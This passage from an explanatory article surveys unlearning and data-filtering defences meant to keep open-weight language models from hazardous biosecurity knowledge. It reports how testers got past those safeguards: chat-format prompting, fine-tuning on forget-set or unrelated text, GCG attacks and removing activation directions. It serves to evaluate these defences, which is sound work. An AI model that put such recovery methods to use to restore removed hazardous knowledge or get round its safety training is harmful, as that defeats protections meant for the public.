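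TAR-Bio-v1, the first of the two published files, scored at the level of guessing on WMDP when the testers used the standard format, but above 45% when they wrapped the same questions in Llama 3's chat formatting and read the answers out of the full replies. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a retain set that contained a lot of hazardous material. They cleaned the set and published a second file, which no longer had the weakness but often produced nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

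The damage extended beyond biology. The second file scored 4.8% on the GSM8K maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama. Its rate of harmful replies on one test of dangerous requests rose from 22.2% to 32.2%, perhaps because the training had weakened the model's tendency to refuse. A developer who checked only WMDP and MMLU would have missed both changes.

In the revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They found that a data-loading bug had caused their tests to reuse shuffling orders from training. After they fixed it, resistance was still consistent at 500 steps but varied at 1,000, the length of the attacks that Qi and colleagues ran. They now claim resistance to "hundreds of steps". That is more than RMU withstood and could deter someone with little time or skill, but it came with a severe loss of general ability in the released model.

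### Results that depend on the random seed

Rosati and colleagues had run into the same difficulty with an earlier defence, RepNoise, described in *Representation Noising* (2024). They trained Llama 2 7B Chat to turn its activations on harmful questions into noise at every layer. They wanted to keep the model from learning to answer harmful requests rather than remove a field of knowledge, but the mechanism is close to RMU's. After fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, the model still refused more than 90% of the test questions.

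They admit in an appendix that the result depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. With one seed the defence lasted for three passes over the harmful data, but with another it failed in a single pass at the same learning rate. Because the method was so sensitive, they used the common default seed for all their main results and did not average over several.

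When Qi and colleagues tested the published RepNoise model with five seeds, the worst runs at two of the three learning rates left it about as harmful as the unprotected Llama. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) re-ran the method and also got results that varied widely with the seed. In one attack, RepNoise's harmfulness scores for three seeds were 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, where lower is safer. A competing defence, BECON, scored 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6, so RepNoise did better only on the first seed.

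### Flat minima

Researchers often picture a model's loss as a landscape, where each possible set of weights is a place and the loss is the height of the ground there. Training goes downhill until it reaches a low point, called a minimum. In unlearning, low ground means that the model has forgotten the material. Near a sharp minimum, a small change to the weights in some direction raises the loss steeply, while near a flat minimum the same change has little effect. Relearning moves the weights a short distance, so forgetting should last longer at a flat minimum.

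In an invented example, the forgetting loss is 0.10 + 50*d*² at distance *d* from one minimum and 0.12 + 2*d*² at distance *d* from another. Ordinary training favors the first minimum because its loss is lower, at 0.10 rather than 0.12. If relearning then moves the weights by 0.2, the loss rises to 2.10 near the first minimum but only to 0.20 near the second.

Researchers originally developed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a way of finding flat minima, to help models do well on new data. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied it to unlearning. Fan and several of the others work at Michigan State University, home of the OPTML Group. They minimise

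(highest value of *L*_forget(θ + δ) for any δ no longer than ρ) + λ · *L*_retain(θ)

where δ is a small change to the weights. At each training step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction in which the forgetting loss rises fastest, works out there how to lower that loss, and applies the correction to the original weights. Fan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01. A value ten times smaller gave little protection, and one ten times larger got in the way of the unlearning.

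Their main tests used Zephyr 7B beta and NPO, the unlearning method that Łucki and colleagues had compared with RMU. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio after one pass of fine-tuning on texts from the forget set.

| Method | Before relearning | After 20 texts | After 40 texts | After 60 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% |

The original Zephyr scores about 64%. After 60 texts, the model trained with SAM had regained about three quarters of what it had lost, so SAM slowed the recovery without stopping it. The limit ρ applies only during training, and a real attacker can exceed it. Some of the gain may be new learning, because the fine-tuning texts came from the forget set. But SAM also helped when the texts were news stories or maths problems, which teach nothing about biosecurity.

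General ability fell here too. The NPO model scored 44% on MMLU without SAM and 42% with it, against 58% for the original Zephyr. Adding SAM to RMU kept MMLU at about 57%, but that model was less robust than NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues think this is because RMU changes only three layers, while an attacker can change all of them.

The developers ran these tests themselves. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) adapts the idea to remove hallucinations, or invented details, from models that handle images as well as text.

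### Who tested FALCON?

In *FALCON*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) claim "robust resistance against knowledge recovery attempts". This University of Liverpool group is different from the Hu and colleagues who studied relearning.

FALCON changes the weights of a single layer. The Liverpool group pick the layer where they estimate that the model's activations on hazardous text and ordinary text overlap least. FALCON replaces RMU's random direction with one that avoids the strongest patterns in the model's activations, and it also pushes activations on hazardous text away from their original values. If the update for forgetting conflicts with the update for preserving other knowledge, the training program subtracts the conflicting part, using the same kind of subtraction that Łucki and colleagues used to remove a direction from Zephyr RMU's activations.

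On Zephyr 7B beta, FALCON lowered the biosecurity score from 63.7% to 26.7% and the cybersecurity score from 43.8% to 25.3%, while MMLU fell by only 0.7 points. When the FALCON group re-ran RMU, it scored 34.5% in biosecurity, worse than the 31.2% that the Center for AI Safety reports for the published file, so part of FALCON's lead comes from a weaker copy of RMU. FALCON's lead was larger on Yi-6B-Chat, where it scored 27.7% and RMU scored 50.8%.

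The Liverpool group ran the recovery tests themselves, on Yi-6B-Chat rather than Zephyr. They used two of the tests that Łucki and colleagues ran on Zephyr RMU, the logit lens and the improved GCG attack. After 2,000 steps of GCG, the biosecurity score was 28.9%, barely above the 27.7% before the attack. This is an improvement on Zephyr RMU, whose score rose to 53.9% under the same kind of attack, though the comparison is between different models.

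The logit lens result is much weaker evidence, because Zephyr RMU passed that test too. Fine-tuning and removing a direction from the activations recovered the most from Zephyr RMU, and FALCON's main recovery tests include neither. Leaving out fine-tuning is odd, since Hu, Huang and colleagues name it in their introduction as a way for attackers to recover unwanted information. FALCON also changes only one layer, and Zephyr RMU's unchanged layers turned out to hold most of the knowledge. Until someone fine-tunes a FALCON model, it is probably safest to treat it as resistant to prompts but untested against people who have the weights.

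### Leaving the text out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by filtering the material out of the training data. The researchers, from EleutherAI (a non-profit AI research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all of their data and some on filtered versions.

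O'Brien and colleagues' filter starts with a list of key terms that another language model drew up from WMDP's biosecurity forget set. It keeps documents with fewer than two of these terms and flags the rest. A small classifier can then review the flagged documents and return harmless ones to the training data. This stage used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the review and discarded everything flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

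O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biothreat-related text. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as other researchers' best post-training defences withstood. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They left TAR out of the comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and earlier tests had found that it damaged models and resisted fine-tuning poorly.

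Zephyr RMU held up much worse, recovering most of its score after training on ten ordinary texts. The difference makes sense, because a filtered model has to learn the material from the attacker's texts. Shang and colleagues trained a Deep Ignorance model on maths problems, and its score hardly changed. This is independent evidence for filtering, though maths problems are a mild attack.

O'Brien and colleagues report that a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts into the prompt or that a search tool retrieves. In their tests, circuit breaking, which works much as RMU does, helped against this. But none of their defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

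Filtering might also work less well on a more capable model, which could work out more from the harmless biology it had read or learn faster from an attacker's texts. The researchers stopped training the unfiltered model when it reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, below Zephyr's 64%, and did not try to match the best models of its size. Filtering does not help a developer who has already trained a model, which was the situation Eldan and Russinovich set out to address.

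*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, objects more broadly to how researchers test open models. People who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because they can alter the prompt or the activations with much less effort, as Łucki and colleagues did with Zephyr RMU. TAR's developers considered only fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether TAR resists these other methods.

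### Checkpoints as research material

The Center for AI Safety said little about what its RMU models were for. O'Brien and colleagues say they released their unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones, some with added defences, so that other researchers could study how removing part of the training data affects a model. They also suggest using the models to test unlearning methods. Researchers could then compare an unlearned copy of the unfiltered model with a filtered model that had never seen most of the material, a kind of control that outside tests of Microsoft's model lacked.

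The Hub user shirasko has a collection called "What-Did-You-Forget". Its description lists 67 unlearned checkpoints made from two base models with four methods, including RMU. The collection later grew to 80 items and added a third base model, Qwen3.5-2B. Each model has fully or partly unlearned a single subject, such as uranium or baseball. The collection is probably meant for comparing methods, since people are unlikely to want an assistant with less knowledge of baseball.

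Each model card gives scores before unlearning, after unlearning, and after relearning. These are the test results for two of the RMU models, shirasko's *gemma-2-2b-it-rmu-uranium* and *qwen3.5-2b-rmu-baseball*.

| Accuracy on | Uranium model | Baseball model |
|---|---|---|
| The subject, before unlearning | 60% | 66% |
| The subject, after unlearning | 32% | 48% |
| The subject, after relearning | 44% | 60% |
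| Similar subjects, before → after unlearning | 74% → 50% | 66% → 40% |
| MMLU, before → after unlearning | 55.1% → 51.8% | 58.8% → 56.0% |

The cards also give adjusted scores, which match a correction for guessing on four-option questions. By that measure, the uranium model kept 20% of its original knowledge after unlearning and had 54% after relearning. The baseball model kept 56% and had 85% after relearning. It kept only 37% on similar subjects, so it lost more there than on baseball itself. The scores on its card therefore show that RMU worked poorly on the baseball model.

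### Did the claims become more cautious?

Shirasko's model cards are much more careful than Microsoft's. They make no general claim of removal, and they list the relearning score next to the unlearning score. The Center for AI Safety's card for Zephyr RMU still gives only the favourable unlearning score. But shirasko doesn't say on the card what text the relearning used, so readers can't tell whether 44% reflects knowledge that survived or facts the model learned again.

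Other releases don't follow the same pattern. Researchers at OPTML Group developed the sharpness-aware method, but the card for their Zephyr model, Reva, is empty, so users can't tell from it whether the group used the method there. The card has no excessive claims, but no warnings either.

Papers have changed more clearly than model cards, at least where outsiders tested the model. TAR's developers reduced their claim of resistance from thousands of fine-tuning steps to hundreds, and now write that attackers can eventually get around such defences. O'Brien and colleagues state in their abstract that their main limitation is that the models can still use information given in the prompt. FALCON's developers make a broad claim of resistance in their abstract, but their tests cover only part of it.

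Qi and colleagues suggest that model developers state the limits of their safeguards, as safe makers do. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. A developer could likewise state which changes to the model they tested, for how many steps and with how many random seeds. In the abstract of the conference version of *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they also warn policymakers and developers against "over-reliance on such methods in their current state".
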